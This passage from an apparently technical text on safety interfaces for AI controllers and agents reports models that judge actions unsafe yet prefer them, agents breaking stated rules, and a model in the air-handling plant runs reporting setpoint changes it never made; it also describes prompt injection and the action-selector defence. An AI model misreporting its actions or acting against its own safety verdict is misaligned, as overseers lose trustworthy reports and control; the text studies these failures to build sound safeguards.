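A language model outputs text, which the interface must turn into a command before any of the earlier checks can apply. The operator can also ask the model whether its own command is safe, and block the command if the answer is no. But experiments from 2026 show that a model's verdict poorly predicts what the model will do.

### Judging an action unsafe and preferring it anyway

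*Says Block, Still Acts* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models on the same workplace scenarios in two forms. In one form the model answered ALLOW or BLOCK to a proposed action, and in the other it chose its next action from several options. In 60 test cases the action was technically possible but broke the stated policy. Qwen3 32B answered BLOCK but still preferred the action in 16 of these cases, Mistral Small 24B in 35, and Gemma 3 27B in all 60.

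The models still had the relevant information when they chose an action. A simple classifier, trained to read the safety verdict from a model's internal activations while it was judging, also worked better than chance while it was choosing. But when the researchers pushed the activations towards BLOCK, the probabilities that the model assigned to each action hardly changed. The effect was 1 to 4 percent of the effect of pushing in a direction derived from the choice of action itself. Adding an external BLOCK message to the prompt did shift the probabilities strongly, so an operator may gain something by feeding a verdict back as text. The experiments did not run any tools, and larger models may behave better.

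Telling the model the rules may not help either. In *MetaAct*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested agents in ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. In some tasks the agent has to select the thermometer before the object it is testing, and the wrong order can end the experiment at once. Agents broke such rules in 70 percent of episodes, whether or not the prompt stated them. In a simulated web shop, they broke rules in 40 percent of episodes when the prompt left the rules out and 39 percent when it included them. When fixed code blocked the forbidden actions, violations fell to 0 percent in ScienceWorld and 1 percent in the web shop.

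*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) attributes mismatches between a model's judgement and its actions to the structure of such systems. The model writes its judgement as text but acts through a separate interface, and nothing forces the two to agree.

### Restricting the tokens a model can generate

A language model writes a command as a series of *tokens*, short pieces of text such as words or digits, and draws each one from a probability distribution. *Constrained decoding* sets a token's probability to zero if it can't lead to a valid command. The designer defines the valid commands with a grammar, such as "the word *inflow*, then a whole number from 0 to 20". After the digit 2, this grammar allows only a 0 or the end of the command, so the model cannot write 25.

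A fixed grammar guarantees that commands are well formed, but like any fixed list of inflows, it can't guarantee that they are safe, because the safe inflows depend on the current level. To guarantee safety, a program has to rebuild the grammar from the permitted set at every step, so that at 2.95 metres, for example, the grammar allows only inflows from 0 to 9.

Masking tokens can also make the model output a command it originally gave a low probability. Suppose the tank is at 2.9 metres, where the highest permitted command is 14, and the model gives 15 a probability of 90 percent, 6 a probability of 9 percent and 12 a probability of 1 percent. A distributional mask over whole commands would raise 6 to 90 percent and 12 to 10 percent. A token mask works digit by digit, so it lets the model start with 1, which has a probability of 91 percent, because 10 to 14 are permitted. It then removes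 the 5, which leaves only the 2. The model therefore outputs 12 in 91 percent of cases, although 12 was originally the least likely of the three. Both masks are safe, but the token mask follows the model's original probabilities less closely.

A masked model also has to output something the grammar allows. For example, it can't write that the gauge looks broken unless the designer has included a command for reporting a problem or asking for help.

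Robots often have to obey rules about time, such as "stay at least 1 metre from the other truck and arrive within 20 seconds". Signal temporal logic is a formal language for writing such rules about measured quantities. *Logically Constrained Robotics Transformers for Enhanced Perception-Action Planning* (2024) gives the rule to a network as an extra input and trains the network to predict movements that satisfy it. This guarantees neither the form of the output nor its effect, because the network can still output a movement that breaks the rule. *Specification-Aware Distribution Shaping for Robotics Foundation Models* (2026) instead changes the action probabilities of an existing robot model, but only as much as needed to reach a chosen level of compliance.

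A mask can enforce a rule about the order of commands by remembering earlier ones. To enforce a rule that the robot stay a metre from the truck, it needs a model of how both move, so that it can predict whether a movement will keep that distance. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) surveyed safety methods for robot manipulation and found limited evidence for those that act while the robot's policy is generating its actions.

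### Tool calls checked by fixed code

Language-model agents usually act through *tool calls*, structured requests that name a function and give its arguments, each with a declared type. Checking the types guarantees that the arguments have the right form. Fixed code can also check the call against the current state and earlier calls.

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, built a checker of this kind for customer-service agents. For each call, the program reads the company's database and works out the facts that the rules need, such as whether an order belongs to this customer. It never takes the model's word for them. It allows a call only if

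- at least one permit covers the action,
- every requirement holds, for example that the customer has confirmed this exact exchange,
- no prohibition applies, and
- no check ended in an error.

Without the last condition, the checker could allow a call because data is missing. For example, a check that the order has not been shipped might pass only because there is no shipping record. The researchers wrote the checker in Lean, a programming language that supports machine-checked proofs, and proved that it allows a call only when the formal policy does.

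The study tested five Qwen models on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop, an airline and a telephone company. Without the checker, the models executed at least 33 calls that the rules forbid. With it they executed none, as expected, because the checker enforces the same rules that define the violations. Task success fell from 72.7 to 70.9 percent, which was not a statistically significant difference. A language model that judged the episodes against the full written policy still found violations in 6.5 percent of them, compared with 9.7 percent without the checker. That judge can be wrong, but the formal rules also leave out parts of the policy that checking tool calls cannot enforce.

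For a booking system, checks like these come close to guaranteeing the effect of a call, because the database is the state and the tool's code determines how it changes. A typed call to set a plant's pump to 20 still requires calculating which commands are permitted.

### Letting the model only choose from a list

*Prompt injection* is an attack that hides instructions in text the model reads, such as a web page or a maintenance note. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a simple defence called the *action selector*. The model translates a person's request into one of several predefined tool calls and never sees the results, so instructions hidden in those results cannot influence it.

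An action selector guarantees the form of the action and protects the model's choice from one source of interference, but the action may still not suit the state of the plant, which the model can't observe. For the tank, the selector should therefore pick setpoints, which are safe whatever the tank's level, rather than inflows.

A short list of allowed commands can make an agent much less useful. Sankar and colleagues also tested their checker on DTap, a benchmark of prompt-injection attacks, with agents that could read records but not change anything. The success rate of attacks placed directly in the user's request fell from 57.9 to 5.9 percent. Success on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1 to 12.5 percent, because many of them required a change.

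### Fourteen runs on an air-handling plant

Joo and Kim (2026), in *Narrow and Deep*, let language models change setpoints on a real plant at the Korea Institute of Energy Research. The plant supplies very dry air to a test chamber, and several research groups use it daily. Every command went through a safety layer that ran the same code in every run and made its checks in a fixed order:

1. Is this setpoint on the list allowed for the run?
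2. Is the value within the permitted range?
3. Has a person written to the plant recently?
4. Does the change respect the plant's rules for automated changes, which set absolute limits, a maximum step, hourly and cumulative limits, and a waiting time between changes?

If a command passed, the layer wrote the value to the plant and read it back. It logged every command, whether accepted or refused.

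In each run, the model could change only one setpoint. The researchers told it the goal but not which setpoint it could change or what the limits were, so it had to learn these from refusals. In eight runs, the goal was to raise the dew point of the air leaving the chamber to between −24 and −21 °C, using a humidity setpoint. In the other six, it was to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C, within a band of 0.3 to 0.9 °C, using the temperature setpoint for the supply air. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, worked on both tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also worked on the dew point. A program prompted the model every ten minutes to continue and restored the original setpoint at the end.

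The layer received 61 commands and refused 25. Of the refused commands, 15 named a setpoint that the run didn't allow, 9 exceeded the cumulative limit and 1 was too large a step. No setpoint changed except through the layer.

A sensible attempt to reach the goal could run into a limit that the model didn't know about, and the layer had to stop it anyway. The refusals therefore don't show that the models were reckless. In 11 of the 15 cases of a forbidden setpoint, the model tried to change the temperature of the chilled water, which the plant's documentation recommends adjusting together with the supply air. The cumulative limit allowed a rise of only about 0.5 °C in the chamber, slightly less than the 0.6 °C the model was asked for.

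The models reached the target band in 12 of the 14 runs. All eight dew-point runs reached it 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command, and four of the six temperature runs took about an hour. The other two temperature runs started with the chamber unusually warm after daytime experiments. In one, the model issued no command for three hours, and the other stopped after 41 minutes, so neither run shows whether the target was achievable.

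In at least four runs, the model reported setpoint changes that it had not made. In one temperature run, it issued no commands for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, four of them with values supposedly read back from the plant. Twice it noted that the setpoint hadn't moved and attributed this to the plant.

Depending on the run, 24 to 68 percent of GLM-5.2's factual claims had no support in the evidence it had at that point. For GPT-5.6 Sol, which read the plant's data at every turn, 4 to 19 percent were unsupported. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two judges that scored the claims, but the other judge's scores followed the same pattern from run to run. Putting the current readings into each prompt and asking again when GLM-5.2 answered without a tool call seemed to reduce its unsupported claims. They made up 31 to 38 percent of its claims in those runs, compared with 47 to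 59 percent in similar but longer runs.

The layer limited what the models did to the plant but not what they reported to people, and false reports can also cause harm. If a model reports that it has raised the tank's level to 2.8 metres for a fire drill, the operator may open the hydrants with the level at 2.0 metres. A rule against false reports is hard to enforce at the interface. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), which turns written policies into machine-checked rules, leaves out a rule against unverified claims of completion because detecting such a claim requires interpreting the model's prose. Joo and Kim conclude that the layer's log should be the record of what happened. An interface can show operators that log next to the model's messages and include it in the model's next prompt.

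The layer guaranteed that the setpoint would stay within limits on its range and how much it could change. It relied on the plant's conventional controls for everything else, and didn't predict the dew point or the chamber temperature.

### Testing proposals in simulation

A checker can simulate each proposal first and judge it by its predicted effect. In *From Detection to Action*, Vyas, Gill and colleagues (2026) used language models to help a process plant recover from equipment faults. The model proposes a recovery plan, a simulator predicts the result, and fixed code checks that result against the plant's interlocks and operating limits. If the proposal fails, the model receives the reasons and tries again. If it finds no acceptable plan in time, a safety system takes over.

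They tested two inexpensive models, ten times per fault, on a simulated mixing plant and a simulated chemical reactor. On the reactor, the model could retry up to five times. The last column shows how many of the GPT-4o mini runs that needed a retry succeeded.

| Plant and fault | GPT-4.1 mini | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o mini, recovered by retrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing, pump failure | 10/10 | 10/10 | 100% |
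| Mixing, weakened pump | 10/10 | 5/10 | 44% |
| Mixing, clogging | 10/10 | 10/10 | 100% |
| Mixing, sensor fault | 10/10 | 6/10 | 33% |
| Mixing, leak | 10/10 | 10/10 | 100% |
| Reactor, fouling | 8/10 | 9/10 | 50% |
| Reactor, weakened pump | 10/10 | 10/10 | none needed |
| Reactor, cooling valve stuck | 10/10 | 4/10 | 0% |

With the cooling valve stuck, GPT-4o mini succeeded on the first attempt in four runs out of ten. Five retries rescued none of the remaining runs, though they would have rescued about 92 percent if each retry had also had a 40 percent chance of success. The retries didn't help because the model kept making the same kind of mistake. With the weakened pump in the mixing plant, it switched on everything needed for the recovery but often switched on the weakened pump as well.

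Vyas and colleagues counted a run as failed whenever the fallback had to take over, so a failed run didn't necessarily endanger the plant. The guarantee covers a command's effect, but only as far as the simulator is accurate. The plant was also simulated, so the tests provide little evidence of how the method would cope with a real plant that differs from its model. The simulator also can't test a recovery from a fault that nobody has modelled.

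Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control*, apply the idea to plans for several machines. In their example, two trucks must cross a square while staying at least 1 metre apart, and a robot arm then unloads them. The model's first plan starts the unloading while the trucks are still moving. A logical check catches this error without simulation. The corrected plan sends both trucks along the diagonals at the same speed, so they would meet in the middle. Only the program that computes the movements detects this conflict, which it reports to the model.

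With GPT-5, the system produced a plan that fulfilled the original request 87.9 percent of the time across seven scenarios. But the language model also writes the formal rules, and if it omits the 1-metre rule, the program can compute a plan that satisfies every rule it was given and still causes a collision.

### Learning the rules from failures

Zhao and colleagues derive a checker's rules from the agent's own failures. A language model compares failed and successful runs and fills in one of six rule templates, such as "do A once before B" or "don't repeat an action that changed nothing". A fixed program turns the completed template into a gate that blocks actions. Before using the gate, the researchers replay old runs through it. They accept it only if it would have blocked an action in at least 30 percent of the failed runs, while blocking at most 15 percent of the actions that had an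 effect and at most 10 percent of the actions in successful runs.

Successful runs matter as much as failed ones. In an early trial that used only failed runs, the model proposed a rule that wrongly blocked 61.4 percent of successful runs. With the full method, average task scores rose by 10.1 points in ScienceWorld and 8.0 points in the web shop.

These gates guarantee that the agent can't take an action that one of the rules describes, but the rules may not cover every danger. In a separate series of ScienceWorld runs, the full method still had a violation rate of 0.167. The rules are also learned from failures that have already happened, which is acceptable in a simulated laboratory but not if the failure is a flooded building. For a plant, the failures could come from a simulator, and the learned rules would then supplement a safe set rather than replace it.

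### Refusals, retries and deadlocks

When the interface refuses a command, it needs to send a safe one instead, because the plant keeps running. For example, the tank might be at 2.9 metres with the pump running at 20 litres per second when the model asks for 20 again. If the interface refuses but leaves the pump running, the level can reach 3.06 metres ten seconds later. If the model sends setpoints, the interface can keep the last accepted one. In many software systems, doing nothing is also safe. If the interface blocks a refund, for instance, no money is paid out.

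When the interface refuses a call, it should give the model the reason. Sankar and colleagues compared a bare denial with a message that named the broken rule and gave a hint. The more detailed message reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719 and raised recovered actions from 34 to 48. Task success rose for four of the five models but fell for the largest. In *Environment Steering* (2026), the feedback also specifies which data the model should use to construct a new call. For the tank, a good message would say that the interface refused 15, that the permitted range is 0 to 9, and that the pump is now running at 4.

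According to *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), the wording of a search tool's refusal determines whether an agent declines to answer. Designers should therefore test these messages on the model they intend to use, and again when they replace it. Zhao and colleagues found that messages alone improved scores but left some violations, blocking alone stopped the violations, and using both gave the best scores.

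Detailed refusals also help a hostile model learn where the limits are, which makes any gap in the rules easier to find. They don't weaken a guarantee that holds for every controller.

An interface can sometimes repair a call itself. If an account has spent 60 of its 100 units and the agent asks to spend 70 more, the interface could reduce the amount to 40, provided the task allows this. This is projection with the extra condition that the new call must still do what the user wanted. In tests on recorded denials, a program by Sankar and colleagues found a provably permitted repair for 88 of the 252 calls denied because of an argument's value, typically in 2 milliseconds.

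Agents can usually complete a task after a call is refused. In *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), they succeeded in 52 of 68 airline trials and 108 of 131 retail trials in which the system refused at least one call. But some agents keep repeating a failed request. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) describes a run in which Grok 4.6 tried to authenticate a customer 18 times with the same wrong PIN until the ten-minute limit expired. It had already looked up the order status the customer wanted, but never reported it. Joo and Kim's set-up ended a run after five refusals in a row, and one run ended that way. A limit on repeated identical requests would stop such loops sooner, without stopping a model that tries something different each time.

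Retries are riskier when a command may already have worked. Setting the level to 2.5 metres twice has the same result as setting it once, but repeating "add 50 litres" adds 100 litres in total, so commands that state a target are safer to repeat. Where that isn't possible, the interface can record each command before sending it and refuse a duplicate until the outcome of the first is known, as Sankar and colleagues do. A model's reply may also contain several calls. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) recommends that if a safety check stops a reply, none of its remaining calls should run, and the model should be told which ones already ran.

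Rules can also make the model's task impossible. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn written company policies into rules for tool calls. The instruction to authenticate the user before any action became a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated. This included the two tools that perform authentication, so the model could never use any tool. A plant could have the same problem if a rule forbade moving a valve until a test had confirmed that it worked, and the test required moving it.

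Written rules can leave a controller with no permitted command, which cannot happen with an interface built on a robustly invariant set. Yu and colleagues check for such deadlocks before using the rules, by confirming that the tools needed to satisfy each condition remain available while it is unmet. Their checks also cover other defects, such as arguments that a tool doesn't have. As a result, 37 percent of the proposed rules for an airline and 13 percent of those for a shop were repaired or rejected.

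A rule can pass these checks and still be wrong, so Yu and colleagues also replayed recorded conversations through the rules. They found one rule that would have refused 95.9 percent of the calls it applied to in conversations where the agent had completed its task.

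## What happens when the plant model is wrong

The safety proof covers the plant model's predictions. For the tank, it shows that if d is between 4 and 8, no permitted inflow can take the predicted water level, h + 0.01(u − d), outside the range from 1.0 to 3.0. The proof applies to the real water level only if that level changes as the equation predicts.

The proof can hold for the real plant even if the model is inexact. For every state in the safe set and every permitted command, the real next state must be one that the model predicts for some disturbance within the bound, because the interface already allows for all of those states. For example, a leak of 1 litre per second does no harm if demand never exceeds 7, because the two together have the same effect as a demand of at most 8, which is within the bound. Errors about states outside the safe set or about forbidden commands don't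 affect the proof, however large they are.

Some designs make no allowance for model error. In *ORN-CBF*, Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2025) train a neural network to approximate the safe set of a plant without disturbances. They prove that the network's set never overlaps an obstacle the robot has observed, and their filter improved success rates for a ground robot and a quadcopter. But the proof doesn't cover a robot that brakes less sharply than its model. Shields that use estimated probabilities have a similar weakness. According to *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, statistical errors in the estimates compromise the shield's guarantee.

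If the model error exceeds the bound, the outcome depends on whether a command can still bring the plant back to a safe state and whether anyone can notice the error in time.

### An overshoot that corrects itself

Suppose the tank's base measures 0.8 square metres instead of 1.0, because the drawings left out a concrete column. Each litre then raises the level by a quarter more than the model predicts:

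next level = h + 0.0125(u − d).

The interface still applies the old limit, u ≤ 4 + 100(3.0 − h). The worst case occurs at 2.84 metres, the highest level at which this limit allows the full 20 litres per second. If demand is 4 litres per second, the model predicts a next level of exactly 3.0 metres, but the water reaches 2.84 + 0.0125 × 16 = 3.04 metres.

At 3.04 metres the limit formula gives an inflow of 0, so the pump stops and the level falls to 2.99. If the controller keeps requesting as much inflow as it can and demand stays at 4, the level settles at 3.0 metres, and each deviation from that level is a quarter the size of the one before. At the lower end of the band, the level can fall to 0.98 metres before it recovers.

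The overshoot stays small because the prediction error is 0.0025(u − d), which is zero when the inflow matches demand. A wider disturbance bound would have prevented the overshoot. The error can add 4 centimetres to a rise and 2 centimetres to a fall, the same as if demand were 4 litres per second lower or 2 higher. Limits calculated for demands from 0 to 10 litres per second would therefore keep the real tank within its band. If the base were larger than modelled, the old limits would be safe, because the level would move less than predicted.

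### A level that keeps rising

The model may have the right area but leave out a pipe that brings in 6 litres of rainwater per second. If demand is 4 litres per second, the level rises by 2 centimetres every 10 seconds even with the pump off. The interface lowers its limit as the level approaches 3.0 metres and then stops the pump, but the water keeps rising at that rate.

A smaller inflow would have caused only a limited overshoot. With 3 litres of rainwater per second, the level would rise no higher than 3.03 metres, where the interface limits the pump to 1 litre per second and total inflow equals the lowest demand. Stopping the pump can offset at most 4 litres per second of extra inflow.

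With 6 litres per second coming in, the real tank's safe set is empty, because demand may stay at 4 litres per second indefinitely. A stricter interface would only delay the flood; keeping the level below 2.5 metres, for example, would gain about four minutes. Preventing the flood requires adding a drain or closing the pipe.

At least the error is easy to notice. With the pump off, the model predicts that the level will fall by 4 to 8 centimetres, but it rises by 2. Someone who compares predictions with measurements when the level is at 2.0 metres has more than eight minutes before it reaches 3.0.

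### A collision without warning

The vehicle from the earlier examples gives no such warning. Its model assumes braking at 5 m/s², but on a wet road the brakes manage only 2.5. At 10 m/s the interface lets it come within 10 metres of the obstacle before requiring full braking. The vehicle then hits the obstacle at

√(10² − 2 × 2.5 × 10) = √50 ≈ 7.1 m/s.

On this road the vehicle needs 20 metres to stop, so it left the real safe set one second before the interface first intervened. During that second it moved at constant speed, as the model predicted. Comparing predictions with measurements would have shown no error, because the vehicle wasn't braking yet. The first evidence came after half a second of braking, when the speed was 8.75 m/s instead of the predicted 7.5. By then the vehicle needed 15.3 metres to stop and had only 5.3 metres left. A short brake test 100 metres earlier would have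 revealed the problem in time.

If the vehicle's brakes are weaker than modelled and it begins full braking at the last permitted moment, it hits the obstacle at v√(1 − k), where v is its speed before braking and k is the real braking strength as a fraction of the modelled strength. Even a 10% shortfall in braking strength leads to a collision at about 32% of the original speed.

| Real braking, compared with the model | Impact speed from 10 m/s |
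|---|---|
| 99% | 1.0 m/s |
| 90% | 3.2 m/s |
| 75% | 5.0 m/s |
| 50% | 7.1 m/s |

### Why optimisation makes errors more dangerous

A cautious controller might never brake hard enough for the weak brakes to matter. If it starts braking at 2 m/s² when it is 25 metres from each obstacle, it always stops in time, even on the wet road. A controller trained to arrive as early as possible brakes at the last moment the interface permits, so the same model error causes a crash.

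The same thing happens with the narrower tank. When a controller keeps the level near 2.0 metres with inflows between 4 and 8, the model's prediction is never off by more than 1 centimetre. When a controller fills the tank as fast as it can, the prediction is off by 4 centimetres at 2.84 metres, where there is no margin for error. An engineer who checked the model against the first controller's log would conclude that it was accurate to a centimetre, and would underestimate the error under the second controller.

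Training can also lead a controller to the commands that the interface wrongly permits. If these make up one in a thousand permitted commands, a controller that chooses at random issues one about every thousand steps. But if they earn a higher reward, perhaps because they let a vehicle go faster, a trained controller may choose them whenever it can. This can happen without the controller detecting the error in the plant model or aiming to cause harm.

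The optimality theorem in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* assumes a filter that prevents every violation, which a filter built on a wrong plant model may not do. With a faulty filter, the same learning algorithms still converge, but to the most rewarding behaviour that the filter allows. The controller will therefore learn unsafe behaviour if the filter allows it and it earns more reward than safe behaviour.

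### Robots that learned to run

In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) tested a filter whose model fitted some robots much better than others. They used a *Koopman model*, which adds computed features to the measured state so that the next state is approximately a linear function of the current state and the command. They fitted it to 10,000 steps of random movement and measured its errors on another 2,000.

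The filter includes a margin ρ for these errors, set at the 95th percentile of the error in the barrier function b. It permits a command only if

predicted next b ≥ 0.1b + ρ.

They compared controllers trained with this filter to controllers trained with no restriction, with a fixed penalty for violations, and with a penalty whose weight adjusts during training. In the cart-pole task, a cart must balance a pole while staying within a stretch of track. The quadrotor must stay above a minimum height. Walker, a two-legged figure, and HalfCheetah, a running robot, must stay within a speed limit. The table shows the percentage of steps that violated the limit, averaged over three training runs.

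| Task | Margin ρ | No restriction | Filter | Fixed penalty | Adjusting penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, tracking | 0.0009 | 35.0 | 0.0 | 18.3 | 33.2 |
| Quadrotor, tracking | 0.0013 | 12.5 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Walker | 0.698 | 77.8 | 37.0 | 13.1 | 3.3 |
| HalfCheetah | 1.782 | 97.9 | 82.8 | 97.8 | 97.7 |

The filter worked well where the margin was tiny. On the two running tasks, the margin was larger than the usual values of b, which here is the speed limit minus the robot's speed. If Walker is 0.5 below the limit, the condition requires it to be about 0.75 below at the next step. So a robot that is already obeying the limit has to slow down sharply, and its motors may be too weak. If they are, the filter relaxes the condition and the guarantee no longer holds.

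When the robot is far over the limit, the condition can be hard to meet even though its right-hand side is negative. At Walker's lowest recorded value, b = −7.8, the condition requires a predicted next value of about −0.08, so the robot would have to lose nearly all its excess speed in one step. Kushwaha and Biron offer another explanation, in which every command satisfies the condition because the right-hand side is negative. However, the high rate of relaxed conditions they report on these tasks is consistent with no command satisfying it.

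The penalties worked better on Walker because they don't depend on a plant model. With the adjusting penalty, the controller also earned slightly more reward than with the filter. On HalfCheetah the penalties had almost no effect. The filter did a little better there but reduced the reward by 70 percent, which Kushwaha and Biron attribute to an extra training penalty for requests outside the filter's limits. Each method had only three runs, and the filter's runs on Walker differed widely, so these results don't justify a general ranking. They are still a reason to compare the model's error with the available room before relying on a filter.

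Kushwaha and Biron acknowledge another weakness in the margin. They measured the linear model's prediction errors while the robot moved at random, but the trained controller moves it differently, so the errors can be larger. A robot moving at random doesn't run, and the impacts of running feet change the robot's speed abruptly, which a linear model predicts poorly.

Training also affected the results of a test that compared three settings for how quickly the filter let Walker approach the speed limit. After 150,000 training steps, all three looked safe because the robot hadn't yet learned to move fast. After a million steps, it broke the limit in 84.5 percent of steps with one setting. With another, the filter overrode 85 percent of the controller's requests, and the controller earned almost no reward. These two settings had only one run each, but they illustrate why testing a half-trained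 controller may reveal little about how safe the finished one will be.

### Average accuracy and the effect of a command

Even a model with small prediction errors can cause a filter to choose the wrong command. To choose between commands, a filter needs an estimate of how much the next state changes when the command changes. For the tank, the model's estimate is 0.01 metre for each litre per second.

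Suppose an operator has always kept the inflow within half a litre per second of demand. The level in the narrower tank then never moved by more than about 6 millimetres in a step. A model in which the level never changes would fit this record to within 6 millimetres, but under that model every inflow is safe at every level in the band.

Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*, analyse this problem for a filter whose plant model and barrier function are both neural networks. The barrier condition weights each command variable by how strongly it affects safety. They prove that errors in these weights come from errors in the networks' slopes, not in their predictions. To learn the slopes, they collected data with random commands across the actuators' full range, then checked the slopes directly.

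For a single barrier condition, there is a proven bound on how far a wrong model can shift the filter's command. One term in the bound grows with the inverse fourth power of the commands' influence on safety, so halving that influence makes the term 16 times as large. Model errors can therefore shift the command most when commands have little influence on safety.

Getting the sign of an effect wrong is worse still, because the filter then pushes the plant towards the danger. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) warns that a mismatch between model and plant can make a filter's corrections point in inconsistent directions. Vamsi and colleagues report a related failure in their simulated racing car. At 6 m/s its front tyres ran out of grip, the calculated effect of steering on the wall barrier changed sign, and the filter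 steered into the wall. They think that the remedy is to plan several steps ahead, and that a more precise barrier wouldn't help.

### A filter that caused collisions

Vamsi and colleagues compared their filter at lower speeds with one based on a simpler, kinematic model, which leaves out tyre forces and assumes that the car goes where its wheels point. A planning program drove the simulated car along a 50-metre track with obstacles, and each filter corrected the planner's commands. The simulated tyres could lose grip, and the motor and steering responded with a delay. The table gives the number of runs with each outcome on 200 track layouts not used to tune the system. A run was unsafe if the car hit something or left the track.

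| Set-up | Unsafe at 3.5 m/s | Unsafe at 4.0 m/s | Successful at 4.0 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner alone | 1 | 12 | 168 |
| Planner with kinematic filter | 58 | 70 | 55 |
| Planner with learned filter | 0 | 0 | 169 |

The kinematic filter made the car far more dangerous. At 3.5 m/s the planner alone was safe in all but one run, but the filter replaced many of the planner's good commands with bad ones. A filter with a wrong model can therefore do more harm than no filter.

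The researchers then made the road more slippery without changing the planner's or the filter's models, and tested 16 layouts at 4.0 m/s. With 85 percent of the original friction, the planner alone was unsafe on 3 layouts and the filtered car on none. With 70 percent, the planner alone was unsafe on 7 and the filtered car on 1. The filtered car also reached the goal more often, on 13 layouts compared with 10 at 85 percent friction, and on 11 compared with 6 at 70 percent.

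So the learned filter tolerated a considerable error in friction, but its guarantee no longer held. It had to relax its barrier condition in 1.4 percent of steps at the higher of the two friction levels and 1.0 percent at the lower, compared with 0.16 percent on the original road. The sample is small, and even the difference between 7 unsafe layouts and 1 could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

Part of the filter's tolerance may come from a margin that the designers had left for other reasons. The filter limits sideways acceleration to 80 percent of what the tyres could deliver on the original road. With 85 percent of the friction, the tyres can still deliver that much, but with 70 percent they can't. This fits the one unsafe run, though a single run is weak evidence. The car was also rarely near its limits, since on the original road the planner's commands required more than 90 percent of the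 available grip in only 4 to 5 percent of steps. A planner that always drove at the limit would have been a harder test.

A filter can also try to detect such changes while it runs. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (2025) describes a shield that infers hidden changes in the plant from its recent behaviour. The shield reduced violations in simulation. The paper also derives a bound on the average rate of harm. The bound depends on the model's prediction error and doesn't rule out harm altogether.

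### A safe level and an empty reservoir

A filter can fail even with a correct model if its safety rule covers too few quantities. Suppose the tank's pump draws from a reservoir, also with a base of 1 square metre, that refills at 5 litres per second, and the safety rule covers only the tank's level. If demand stays at 8 litres per second, the pump has to deliver that much on average to hold the level, so the reservoir loses 3 litres per second. A reservoir filled to 3 metres runs dry after about 17 minutes. The tank's level stays safe until then, but afterwards the pump can't deliver enough water to hold it.

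Choi, Tomlin and colleagues (2025), in *When are safety filters safe?*, study such hidden states in barrier filters. One of their examples has three quantities and a single command u:

- rate of change of x₁ = x₂
- rate of change of x₂ = u
- rate of change of x₃ = 3x₁ + x₂ + ax₃.

The filter has to keep x₁ from falling below zero. To do this, it also limits how fast x₁ can fall by keeping 2x₁ + x₂ at zero or above. Adding these two conditions shows that 3x₁ + x₂ can never be negative. If a = 1 and x₃ starts positive, x₃ therefore grows at a rate at least equal to its own size. After 10 seconds, x₃ is at least 22,000 times its starting size whatever the controller does, even though x₁ stays within its limit.

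Without the filter, an ordinary controller brings all three quantities to rest. To stop x₃ from growing, it makes 3x₁ + x₂ negative for a while, which the filter prevents. If a = −1, x₃ settles by itself and the filter does no damage. Choi and colleagues prove that, for linear plants with one command, their condition for keeping the whole state bounded is met only if the hidden states settle on their own. Control engineers call this kind of condition a *minimum phase* condition.

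In another example, the filter pushes a cart to keep the pole balanced on it within 60 degrees of upright. In a simulation that started with the pole at 30 degrees, the pole stayed within its limit, but the cart drifted further and further away. A controller designed to steady both the pole and the cart stopped the drift, but only when the filter was set to let the pole's angle change quickly enough.

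A second command that acts directly on x₃ can also help. When Choi and colleagues added one, the filter could keep x₁ above zero and x₃ bounded at the same time. They conclude that the designer must not use the filter when there is only one command and a = 1.

Leaving quantities out of a model to make the safe set easier to compute can cause the same problem. If the model includes the reservoir's level and a lower limit on it, fixed-point iteration returns an empty safe set, because demand can stay at 8 litres per second while only 5 arrive. The designer then learns before the pump starts that the plant needs a larger supply.

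## Error margins and certificates estimated from data

An interface can still guarantee safety with an imperfect plant model if it permits only commands that are safe for every plant the designer considers possible. The wider that range of plants, the more commands the interface blocks that would be safe on the real plant. Recorded data can narrow the range, but then the guarantee also depends on the plant continuing to behave as it did when the data was recorded.

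### The cost of a fixed margin

Suppose the engineer knows only that the tank's base measures between 0.8 and 1.2 square metres. The level rises fastest on the smallest base, so the interface has to ensure that

h + 0.0125(u − 4) ≤ 3.0, which gives u ≤ 4 + 80(3.0 − h).

The lower limit becomes u ≥ 8 − 80(h − 1.0) in the same way. The value 1.2 has no effect, because a larger base only makes the level change more slowly. The whole band from 1.0 to 3.0 metres is still robustly invariant, and the limits on the controller are only slightly tighter. It can use full pump power up to 2.80 metres instead of 2.84, and at 2.9 metres it can request at most 12 litres per second instead of 14.

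The margin restricts the controller so little partly because it matches the form of the error. The engineer could also protect the narrow tank by leaving the area at 1 and widening the demand range to between 0 and 10. This rule would again allow full power up to 2.80 metres, but its limit would fall to 10 litres per second at 2.9 metres and to 0 at 3.0, where the rule with the margin still permits 4.

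In other systems, a margin can force much more caution than conditions require. If a vehicle's brakes may deliver anything from 2.5 to 5 m/s², its safety limit has to be based on 2.5. At 10 m/s, it then has to keep 20 metres of stopping distance, even on a dry road where 10 metres would be enough. If its sensors reach only 10 metres ahead, it has to slow to 7.1 m/s.

A margin can also leave no safe set. If the tank's level had to stay within a band of 4.5 centimetres, a controller could keep it there with a base of exactly 1 square metre, because variation in demand would spread the next level over 4 centimetres. With a base of 0.8 square metres, the spread would be 5 centimetres, so no inflow would be safe at any level.

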